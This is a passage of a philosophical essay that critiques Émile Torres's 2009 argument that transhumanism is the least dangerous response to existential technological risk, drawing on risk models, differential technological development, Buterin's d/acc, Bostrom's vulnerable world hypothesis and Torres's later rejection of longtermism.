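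The 2024 version answers the first doubt, because technology now raises the hazard directly. It deals with the second by assuming that, when β is greater than α, society can always become safer by putting the gains from new technology into protection. Thorstad's asteroid example calls this assumption into question. A planner could ban asteroid deflection, but that would leave people exposed to asteroids. The third doubt remains, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on facts about particular dangers and governments that a general model cannot supply.

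Another reply is that some dangers do not recur. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is a single trial. Either nobody can build it, or people build it and either survive or don't. If they survive, a well-meaning superintelligence with control over the world might remove the other risks too. Thorstad left this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. Such a superintelligence would provide the lasting fall in risk that the break-even calculation requires, but only if it prevented every serious danger, including dangerous successors to itself, and remained well-meaning for as long as it was in control.

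The history of risk also removes a reason for thinking the hypothesis extremely unlikely. The annual risk was low for most of human history, so if it is high now, it has already changed once and could change again. However, this is not a reason to expect the next change to be downwards.

The hypothesis can affect what we should do even if it is improbable. In Thorstad's example, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if safety is two centuries away, and a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. Someone who sees a one in ten chance that safety is two centuries away should still value the cut at about 16 centuries.

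If safety is impossible, every programme ends in extinction, but some end later than others. The programme with the best chance of reaching safety is therefore not necessarily the best choice. Suppose the transition carries an immediate 10 per cent risk and has only a one in ten chance of reducing the later risk at all. Nine times out of ten, people would accept the immediate danger for no benefit. Whether the transition is wise then depends on how we weigh a small chance of a very long future against a better chance of surviving the next few centuries.

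### Accepting danger for the sake of people alive now

The arguments above justify danger now on the grounds that it makes survival more likely later. Others justify it by the technology's benefits to living people, and these can favour a course that makes extinction more likely. Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the growth that AI could bring with the risk that it kills everyone. According to *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, Jones finds that people who are cautious about risk should not accept much danger for wealth, since even infinite wealth might not be worth it. For example, if people already have 80 per cent of the well-being that any amount of money could give them, no increase in wealth would justify more than a 20 per cent risk of death. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that a planner would tolerate very little risk of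 extinction when γ, which they call θ, is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think humanity can survive indefinitely under the same condition, so the people most willing to pay for safety would also be the least willing to gamble on AI for higher consumption.

Jones makes an exception if AI would help people live longer, and Bostrom builds his case on that possibility. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. If someone with 40 years left could live for 1,000 more, even a 5 per cent chance of success would raise their expected remaining life from 40 years to 50. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he says in his introduction to the paper that he set aside the question of which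 timing would minimise existential risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. Torres cannot use Bostrom's argument to support Premise 2, because longer lives for the survivors do not make annihilation less likely.

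## Speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones

In the growth models, the main choice is how fast technology advances, but people could also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Torres mentioned the idea twice in the 2009 paper but did not include it among the programmes that transhumanism had to outperform.

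The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in 20, and that each year in between carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over that ten-year gap is about 9.6 per cent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the gap would shrink to five years and the risk to about 4.9 per cent. If people instead delayed the danger by five years and brought the defence forward by five, both would arrive in year 15, leaving no gap.

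### The principle and its refinements

*Notes on Differential Technological Development*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), reprints a passage in which Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. But he thought people could still affect how fast each technology develops. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

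Technologies could easily have developed in a different order. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as when engineers fitted nuclear weapons with code locks in the 1960s. Defensive technologies reduce the harm a dangerous technology does without changing it, as vaccines do for an engineered virus. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

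These three kinds fail in different ways. A safety technology works only if whoever controls the dangerous technology cooperates. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the code locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. A substitute doesn't stop people who want to cause harm, because they have no reason to choose the safer technology. Only defensive technologies can protect people from an enemy who refuses to cooperate, so they matter most against the small malicious groups that Torres fears.

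Governments can speed up a technology if they spend enough. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more encouraging example, because the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 per cent, so early support can start a process that later pays for itself.

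Slowing a technology is easier when it depends on something scarce, but few dangerous technologies have a bottleneck as convenient as the one for advanced computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is enormous and surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

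### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a similar idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but thinks AI is different enough from other technologies to need special care. He calls his position "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration.

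Buterin looks for technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples for disease include better ventilation, air filters, rapid tests and vaccines. His examples for computing include encryption and mathematical proofs that a program does what its designers intended. He also wants tools that help people judge what is true, such as the feature on the social network X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts. A notice for his talk *The d/acc Vision* (2024) also lists physical resilience, longevity and neurotechnology.

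Buterin has a political reason for preferring defence. Where attack is easy, people need a powerful protector and have to hope that it treats them well. Small communities can stay both safe and free if they are easy to defend, and he gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. He prefers decentralised technologies for the same reason. An air filter that anyone can buy, for instance, protects its owner without giving anybody else control. In a passage quoted by Unchained, he complains that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

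In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin conceded that speeding up protective technologies might not be enough, writing that "we can't just accelerate the good", as quoted by Bitcoinist. According to Coinlive's summary, his update proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would consider a "soft pause", in which the world's industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. This could cut the available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. It would also give a few institutions great power over everyone else, which d/acc was meant to avoid.

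### A rival to transhumanism or a careful version of it

Torres writes that differential development "might offer some protection" against risks we can anticipate, such as grey goo. It would not protect us from unforeseen side effects, which Torres thinks are the most worrying, judging by the past. Torres adds in a note that the danger will keep rising even if people adopt such strategies.

Both comments could be true without being a reason to prefer the transhumanist programme. Let *F* be the foreseeable danger from advancing GNR technologies, and *U* the unforeseen danger. Hastening all of these technologies carries a danger of *F* + *U*. If differential development removes a fraction *e* of *F*, the danger falls to (1 − *e*)*F* + *U*, which is lower however large *U* is. For example, if *F* is 6 per cent, *U* is 10 per cent and *e* is one half, the total falls from 16 to 13 per cent. Torres's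 second comment doesn't address Premise 2's comparison between programmes, because it compares the future with the present.

Torres also draws too sharp a line between the two kinds of danger. Some defences work against threats nobody has identified. A good respirator, for example, will stop a new virus as well as a familiar one. Slowing a technology also allows more time to notice its side effects while few people are using it.

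Torres could reply that enhanced minds would foresee more, but a supporter of differential development can agree and add cognitive enhancement to the technologies to speed up, as Bostrom did in 2002. Buterin's essay likewise favours brain-computer interfaces as a way for people to keep up with AI. Differential development is therefore a rule for setting priorities that several of Torres's programmes could follow. Transhumanists could use it to decide which enhancements to develop first, and a society that forbade altering people could use it to put vaccines ahead of riskier research.

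The paper gives some support to the view that Torres's programme already includes this rule. Torres endorses the idea, found in parts of the transhumanist literature, that the remedy for our situation is more technology "designed and implemented in a strategically prudent manner". Nielsen observes that differential development assumes "the cure for technology is more technology". On this reading, differential development is a more careful form of rational capitulationism.

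Either reading creates a problem for the argument by elimination. If differential development is a separate programme, it is another rival missing from Torres's list, like the narrow bans. If the transhumanist programme includes it, Torres has to let the other programmes include it too. Transhumanism would then have to be safer than a version of steady-as-she-goes that also develops vaccines and detectors early and differs only in not altering people, and Torres does not compare the two.

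### Telling protection from danger

This approach assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen found that well-informed people often think the classification is obvious but disagree about it. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they would help us keep up with AI, while others thought they were obviously offensive because a company or government could use them to dominate people. When President Reagan proposed a missile shield in the 1980s, many analysts feared that this seemingly defensive technology would make a country more willing to strike first by protecting it from retaliation.

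Nielsen questions some of the examples of protective technologies that Bostrom gave in 2002. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, partly because it could help develop defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, and points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Bostrom also listed surveillance as protective, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless people design it very carefully.

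Experts can miss the danger even when they are looking for it. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar waves. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it in designing stealth aircraft.

Sandberg thinks a technology's risks are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, advises scientists not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bombs.

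Sorting technologies into protective and dangerous ones can be useful even if it is imperfect. If each correct choice lowers the danger by one unit and each mistake raises it by one, a funder who is right 70 per cent of the time achieves 40 per cent of what a perfect one would, and a funder who is right half the time has no net effect. But the average is misleading if a single mistake could be catastrophic, so the method is safest where technologies are easy to classify and a mistake would do little harm.

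### Who would choose

The choice is also hard to time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains a dilemma named after the scholar David Collingridge, in which people know too little about a new technology's effects to control it early. By the time they know enough, industries and users depend on it and resist control.

Slowing a technology is also harder than speeding one up, because it usually requires everyone to agree. If 20 laboratories can each carry out a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic works in favour of protective technologies. If 20 funders each have a 5 per cent chance of recognising the value of a new vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is also about 64 per cent.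 This is a good reason to put more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into slowing dangerous ones.

Protective technologies still need funding. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen agrees with Leigh that markets supply too little safety, and adds that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to correct this. He suggests that governments could tax AI companies for the harm they cause, much as a carbon tax charges polluters, though he admits that future harms are harder to price than present ones.

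He also worries that if the answer to each technological danger is another technology, the people who design and build technology will gain power whether the dangerous or the protective one prevails. The decentralised tools Buterin prefers reduce this problem but do not remove it, because most people cannot check whether the encryption or vaccine they rely on works.

### Technologies that may have no defence

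Developing defences before dangerous technologies works only if an adequate defence is possible. Bostrom explores the possibility that none is by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. We also cannot put balls back, because a technology cannot be uninvented.

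His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before physicists investigated. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could not have kept the method secret or removed such common materials from circulation, and a few people in every large population would have used a bomb.

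Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

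Technology that makes destruction easy for individuals is only one kind of vulnerability. A technology could also reward whichever state attacked first, or give millions of people an incentive to cause small harms that would together ruin the world, as a much worse version of global warming would. Or it could have a hidden flaw that caused a disaster as soon as anyone used it. Vaccines and shields would do little about these other three kinds.

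Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Humanity could survive either, so the hypothesis could be true without making extinction likely. Only a stricter version, which Bostrom defines but does not focus on, supports Torres's fear of self-annihilation.

Bostrom accepts that differential development can buy time even in a vulnerable world, but it cannot provide lasting safety where attack keeps its advantage. He also doubts that moral enhancement, or improving people's motives, would help much. Suppose that 1,000 people want to destroy civilisation, and that the number who must act for it to fall is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the group to 500 then lowers the risk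 by log₁₀(2)/3, or only about 10 per cent. With a million such people and a scale that runs to a million, halving the group lowers the risk by about 5 per cent.

The general remedy he describes is far-reaching surveillance and effective global government. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges serious drawbacks but says almost nothing about them, because he aims to identify one consideration, not to reach a final verdict.

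A world government could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Governments have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, and a world government would have no rival to restrain it, while its victims would have nowhere to flee. It might also secretly develop the most dangerous weapons to stay in power. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

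Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis" that such easy means of ruin are extremely unlikely to appear, which he thinks many technology enthusiasts assume without argument. But he wants to avoid a police state, and asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for mass destruction while guaranteeing privacy and liberty. He suggests outside oversight and dividing the work among bodies with different motives, but how to design such a system is still a research question.

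Bostrom and Buterin disagree most clearly about who should hold dangerous tools. Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Sandberg wants better software to screen those orders for dangerous sequences. Both proposals are much milder than universal surveillance. They do concentrate control, but it's hard to see how a fully decentralised system could stop a determined buyer.

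A more optimistic reply to the urn argument is that most black balls have antidotes, so people should draw as many balls at once as they can. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw them one at a time, the antidote has an even chance of coming first. If they draw five at a time, the chance that it comes first or in the same handful rises to 72 per cent. But an antidote also has to be deployed after it is discovered. A vaccine has to reach billions of people to counter a pathogen that someone needs to release only once.

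### Whether defence keeps pace with attack

The COVID-19 vaccines are probably the best recent example of a protective technology developed quickly. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

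Researchers developed COVID-19 vaccines quickly because they had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing messenger RNA vaccines, which can be adapted to a new virus by changing their genetic sequence. They had built much of the defence before the threat appeared, as advocates of differential development recommend. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year.

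Yet about 1.5 million people had already died of confirmed infections when Britain authorised the vaccine. Designing it took days, and most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing. If a virus had spread as fast but killed half of those it infected, 11 months would have been too long to wait. An attacker could also release several pathogens together or choose one that existing vaccines do not stop. The vaccine shows that protection can sometimes catch up with a natural threat, but keeping ahead of an intelligent attacker is harder.

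The gap between discovery and protection is even clearer in software. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Many users had not installed it two months later, so a malicious program called WannaCry was able to use the flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting many British hospitals.

Finding a software flaw can protect users or endanger them, depending on whether the maintainers repair it before an attacker learns of it. AI can search thousands of programs at once, but the maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. AI could therefore find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, although most flaws never lead to an attack and AI can also help write the repairs.

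In both cases a remedy existed well before it reached everyone who needed it. Spending on factories, testing and software maintenance may therefore do as much to keep defence ahead as spending on inventing new defences.

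## Whether the position is coherent

Simon Young charged that a pessimistic transhumanist is a contradiction in terms, which Torres called "completely false". The simplest way to answer Young is to describe a situation in which claims of the same form are all true. Suppose a bad map has led some climbers halfway up a cliff. Going up has put them in danger and gained them nothing, and the weather is getting worse. They estimate a 10 per cent chance of falling if they continue to the top, 20 per cent if they go back down and 30 per cent if they spend the night on a ledge. They should continue to the top, although they are right to be gloomy and to blame the climb so far. All four claims of rational capitulationism have a counterpart in this story, so their form does not prevent them from being true together.

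Young may have meant something less strict, that transhumanism is hopeful by nature. Danaher (2023) defends a view like this in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, a reply to the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a "positive pessimist" who believes that life is mostly suffering but that technology can relieve some of it. Danaher thinks transhumanism makes more sense as the belief that technology will help the good outweigh the bad, both for us and for our posthuman successors. His argument is about what makes the doctrine compelling, and a pessimist can accept an uncompelling doctrine without contradiction. Torres's pessimism also differs from Sorgner's because it is about humanity's survival, and a person can think that humanity probably won't last but that most lives are good.

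Danaher asks those who define optimism as the view that technology makes things better, "Better relative to what?" Torres similarly needs to say what technology is dangerous relative to.

### Raising risk least and lowering it

Torres draws two conclusions without separating them. In the formal argument, Torres concludes that the transhumanist programme is the choice for anyone who wants to "maximally minimize the inevitable increase" in the probability of self-annihilation. Shortly afterwards, Torres concludes that enhancing our ability to think "will greatly augment our collective ability to survive", which would mean that transhumanism makes us safer instead of only doing the least damage.

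The claim that transhumanism is the best choice and the claim that it protects people could each be true without the other. Suppose the risk is now 20 per cent. If transhumanism would raise it to 25 per cent and every alternative would raise it to 30, transhumanism is the best choice but protects nobody. If transhumanism would lower it to 15 per cent and a well-enforced ban would lower it to 10, transhumanism protects people but is the wrong choice.

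The two conclusions also need different support. The comparative one follows from Premise 2, which Torres defends mainly by describing what would go wrong under the rivals. This conclusion could be true even if no drug or implant ever made anyone wiser. The protective conclusion requires enhanced people to remove more danger than their creation adds, and the break-even calculation shows that the reduction must also last. The warning about underground laboratories doesn't show that either requirement would be met. In the comparison with steady-as-she-goes, however, the comparative conclusion also depends on enhanced people providing protection.

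"Increase" is ambiguous too. Torres supports Premise 1, that the transhumanist programme would increase the danger, by pointing out that transhumanists want to hasten GNR technologies, the riskiest that humans have ever devised. That suggests the programme is more dangerous than leaving those technologies undeveloped. But broad relinquishment aims to leave them undeveloped, and according to Premise 2 it is more dangerous than transhumanism. Read this way, the premises come close to contradicting each other.

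Torres can avoid the inconsistency by distinguishing a world without the technologies from an attempt to bring one about. Such a world might be safer than the transhumanist one, while the attempt might be more dangerous because some laboratories would work in secret. Premise 1 would then compare transhumanism with a world that nobody can bring about.

Taking today's level of danger as the baseline is simpler, and Torres's remark that the world will not get safer "relative to the past and present" supports this reading. Suppose that the risk is now 5 per cent a century and would be 20 per cent under transhumanism and 30 per cent under steady-as-she-goes. Transhumanism then raises the risk by 15 percentage points compared with today but lowers it by 10 compared with steady-as-she-goes. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second matters to someone choosing between the programmes.

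An increase in risk is also inevitable in a trivial sense, because the probability that a catastrophe has happened by a given date can never fall as the date moves later. If the risk is 0.2 per cent a year for ten years and 0.01 per cent a year for the next ten, the cumulative risk rises from about 1.98 per cent after the first decade to about 2.08 per cent after the second, even though the annual risk has fallen to a twentieth of what it was. If Torres means this kind of increase, it is no cause for pessimism and is compatible with the protective conclusion.

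### The existential risk singularity and the remedy

The existential risk singularity is harder to reconcile with a remedy. By definition, reaching it would virtually guarantee self-destruction, so any reduction in risk that enhanced people achieved beforehand would be temporary.

The choice of programme depends on the conditions under which the singularity would occur. If it will occur whatever we do, all the programmes end in near-certain destruction and differ mainly in how long they take. If it will occur only because people are hastening GNR technologies, we should stop hastening them. Torres's deductive argument supports stopping, since it derives the exponential growth of risk from the exponential growth of those technologies. The singularity hypothesis favours transhumanism only if the singularity would occur under the rival programmes and enhanced minds could prevent it.

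Enhanced people might be able to manage risks that we cannot. In the companion essay, Torres describes the singularity as the point where the growth of risks exceeds what "we 'normals' could possibly comprehend", and enhanced people would by definition comprehend more. But the programme that enhances them also speeds up the risks. Suppose that new risks now appear at one-eighth of the rate people can handle, and that the rate of new risks doubles every ten years. People would reach their limit in 30 years. If enhancement let them handle four times as many risks, they would reach it in 50. But if the programme also made the rate of new risks double every five years, enhanced people would reach their limit in 25 years, five years sooner than people would without the programme.

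To prevent the singularity, people's ability to handle risks would have to keep growing at least as fast as the risks. A single improvement in human ability can therefore only postpone it. Torres gives no reason to expect such sustained growth, and if defences could keep pace, the case for predicting a singularity would be much weaker.

Torres can avoid a contradiction by treating the singularity as a possibility. The companion essay does this, calling the hypothesis "fundamentally cautious in nature" and using it to urge more reflection as GNR technologies develop. Someone can warn that an event might happen and still try to prevent it. But such a warning is also a reason to develop technology more slowly, whereas Torres's transhumanism includes a duty to hasten the technologies that enhancement requires.

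### Whether enhancement can do more than repair

Torres's historical argument raises a related difficulty. Enhancing people to control new technologies, like building a defence against grey goo, may only restore lost safety. Torres is careful to avoid inconsistency by not calling enhancement progress. A note to the companion essay warns readers to be suspicious of words such as "advancement" and "enhancement" until the values behind them are clear. Restoring lost safety is also worth doing, even if it makes people no safer than they were before the loss.

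A greater problem is that, on Torres's account, technical remedies create new problems. Suppose that every two remedies create, on average, one new problem as serious as those they solved. Starting from one problem, people will have to solve 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two in all. In general, if each remedy creates an average of *c* new problems and *c* is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − *c*). The total is ten when *c* is 0.9, and people never finish when *c* is 1 or more.

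Torres's remedy can work only if *c* is below 1, but the historical argument is meant to convince us that *c* is high. Torres does not exempt enhancement from this argument. In the December paper, Torres asks what "thalidomide-like effects" treatments for ageing might have, referring to the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. If unforeseen side effects are the most worrying danger, as Torres believes, it is odd to expect few of them from altering the human brain.

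This is a conflict in the evidence rather than in the logic. Torres could argue that better minds, unlike other inventions, would reduce *c* itself by helping people foresee side effects. But people would still have to develop the first enhancements without enhanced foresight.

### The collider and the enhancement laboratory

Torres's views on the Large Hadron Collider show how hard it was to apply the position consistently. In an April 2010 post on *Philosophical Fallibilism*, Torres argued that the collider should be temporarily shut down. Torres thought the more than $6 billion spent on it could have gone towards hunger, pollution and the study of existential risk, or towards enhancement technologies. Longer lives would give physicists more time to finish their projects, and better minds would help every science. Enhanced minds might even be necessary for physics, if a theory of everything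 is beyond unaided brains.

Closing one collider differs from banning a field of research. Nobody could build a 27-kilometre collider in secret, so the argument that bans drive research underground doesn't apply, and Torres's main complaint was about priorities rather than danger. It is consistent to want some technologies sooner and others later.

The standard Torres used to decide which research to postpone also counts against most enhancement research. Torres wanted to postpone any project without a high probability of helping to contain the dangers of this century. The astronomer Martin Rees had defended basic physics on the grounds that it and more practical research help each other. Torres replied that people who are serious about the future should put work aimed directly at the problem ahead of work that might help indirectly. But most enhancement research would also help only indirectly.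 A memory drug, for example, would not itself stop a pandemic, though it might help someone design a better vaccine or a worse virus.

Torres used the lobotomy as an example of confident science that people later regarded with horror. Its inventor, Egas Moniz, won a Nobel Prize in 1949. Because a lobotomy alters the brain, the example is at least as much a reason for caution about neural implants as about colliding protons.

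Torres acknowledges part of the tension in a note to the post, conceding that the two reasons for closing the collider "may or may not be compatible", because someone could also use the moral argument against enhancement and say that we should help people now instead of developing dangerous new technology. Torres mentions Walker's answer, that posthumans would be the best protection against these risks. If Walker is right, both arguments favour enhancement research, but otherwise the moral argument counts against it as well as against the collider. Here too, Torres's practical advice depends on the conclusion that posthumans would provide this protection.

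### Doing more of what caused the danger

An essay in the magazine New Philosopher presents Torres, under the name Verdoux, as a pessimist who thinks we have gone too far to stop developing technology. Its author finds this irrational, citing the popular definition of insanity as repeating the same action and expecting a different result. In the author's view, we have multiplied the threats to our existence in 75 years and now propose to do more of what produced them.

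Torres can reply that the objection uses the word "technology" too broadly. Vaccines and nerve gas are both products of chemistry and biology, but a country that makes vaccines after a gas attack is not repeating its enemy's mistake. The objection would also rule out filters for water polluted by industry. The climbers on the cliff are right to keep climbing, even though climbing put them in danger.

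The objection is stronger as an argument from experience. If people have often adopted technical remedies with too much confidence, they should expect to do so again unless they change how they choose. Torres proposes such a change, because enhanced people would make the later choices. But the companies, governments and markets that produced the earlier mistakes would develop and distribute the enhancements, and Torres doesn't explain why they would do better this time.

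The New Philosopher essay also questions whether anything would be left to save. Its author lists suffering, doubt, frailty and death among the features that make us human, and accuses transhumanists of wanting to remove them. This is a different objection, because a programme could be an excellent way for *someone* to survive without preserving what the author values.

### Whether pessimists can inspire anyone

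Hughes's complaint that rational capitulationism doesn't stir the soul is about whether the position motivates people, not whether it is true. He wanted transhumanists to listen to pessimists such as Torres but also to recover their capacity for vision and hope. He argued that transhumanists fall too easily into fatalism without some confidence that people can cooperate and plan.

Hughes's own recommendation is very close to what Torres had already said. Hughes describes the outlook of the IEET with a phrase from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, "optimism of the will and pessimism of the intellect". Two months earlier, Torres had called the same combination practical optimism and theoretical pessimism, and had compared it with the view of the writer Dale Carrico. Hughes's article also quotes, with approval, Carrico's distinction between people who profess to believe in progress and people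 who work for it.

Practical optimism isn't optimism by Danaher's definition, because it includes no belief that good will prevail. It is a willingness to make an effort, and low odds do not make an effort pointless, because its value depends on how much it improves the odds. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 10 to 15 per cent saves as much, on average, as raising it from 85 to 90. Torres's attitude is therefore reasonable as long as the outlook is bad but changeable. It would stop being reasonable close to an existential risk singularity, when no effort could make much difference.

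Hughes may still be right about the practical effect. Reducing existential risk requires many people to work for decades on something they may never see succeed, and a movement that calls itself capitulationist will probably struggle to recruit them. If so, the doctrine could be correct and still do less good than a more cheerful one. Its supporters could respond by choosing a better name.

### What the choice of programmes leaves out

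*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) raises a more serious worry, although it is about AI executives and investors, not Torres. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts that seven of them published between 2017 and 2025, labelling sentences by how the author treated technology and its risks. In 13 texts, the author admitted a risk and then answered, excused or played it down in a way that favoured technology. In the other, a manifesto, Marc Andreessen admitted no risks. Pérez-Urbina argues that repeating this pattern makes more technology seem the natural answer to technological harm, until other remedies look impractical.

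The evidence for the pattern is better than the evidence that it crowds out other remedies. Pérez-Urbina did not study how readers respond and deliberately avoids claims about it, so the crowding out is his interpretation. The sample is also small, and several of the authors in it proposed laws or institutions alongside technical fixes.

Torres argues along the same lines, accepting that technology is the danger and then recommending more of it. Torres does at least consider giving technology up and offers reasons against it. But all four programmes address how much technology to have, and none is mainly about who controls it, who inspects it, who pays when it does harm or how rival governments could come to trust one another. The elimination had gaps partly because Torres sorted the options by quantity of technology, which left no place for better institutions as a remedy.

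In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković offers a defence that would apply here. Becker, a science journalist, argues that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and require social solutions. Ćirković replies that social solutions, properly understood, are technology too. He cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who defined technology as "the active human interface with the material world".

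If treaties and inspections count as technology, then recommending more technology cannot displace them. But a moratorium and the organisation needed to enforce it would also count. Relinquishment would become another way of having more technology, and transhumanism would lose its contrast with its rivals. Ćirković defends the slogan by removing most of its content. He also defines transhumanism broadly, as any thought or action assuming that people can rationally improve the human condition by solving problems, a definition that most of its critics would meet.

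Ćirković's other argument bears more directly on Premise 2. He believes any middle way between transhumanism and hostility to humanity is unstable and will collapse into one or the other. Evolution will continue whatever we prefer, he says, and a liberal society that leaves people as they are will eventually meet a fanatic with weapons of mass destruction. This is a broader objection to steady-as-she-goes than Torres's fear of secret clinics. But a policy that cannot last forever may last for centuries, and it could be the safest one available during that time. Fanatics are also a problem for transhumanists, who would have to deal with them before enhanced people existed and might face enhanced fanatics afterwards.

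### What Torres later gave up

Torres no longer holds the position. According to the online article *Émile P. Torres*, Torres identified as a transhumanist for about the first decade of their career, and also as a longtermist and an effective altruist. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give overriding importance to the very long-term future. Torres published a book defending the general idea of longtermism in 2017, but by 2021 was one of its best-known critics.

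The change left much of the 2009 diagnosis in place.

| Part of the 2009 position | Torres's later view |
|---|---|
| The outlook is bleak | Kept |
| Technology is the main source of existential danger | Kept |
| History shows no overall progress | Apparently kept |
| A moratorium on a whole field is implausible | Given up for AI |
| Greater-than-human minds are our best protection | Given up |
| Humanity succeeds if only posthumans survive | Given up |
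| We ought to pursue radical enhancement | Given up |

Torres's 2026 essay on mourning for the future is, if anything, gloomier than the 2009 paper. There is less evidence about Torres's later view of progress, but Torres's CV lists a 2025 survey of the world's suffering called *Do We Live in Hell?*, which does not suggest a conversion to progressionism.

Torres gave the main reasons for the break in two essays. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres attacks the idea that humanity fulfils its "potential" by replacing itself with posthumans, colonising the universe and filling it with enormous numbers of people, many of them in computer simulations. Torres argues that anyone who accepts this goal can justify neglecting almost everyone alive. Torres quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who calculate that if 10¹⁴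 people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). Torres fears that people who reason this way will treat climate change, and even mass killing, as minor setbacks.

In the same year, Torres argued in the Aeon essay *Against longtermism* that putting humanity's potential above everything else could make extreme harm to living people more likely. A sympathetic philosopher writing in The Conversation took its target to be people "betting everything upon big tech". That phrase fairly describes what Torres had recommended in 2009, although Torres had expected the strategy to fail.

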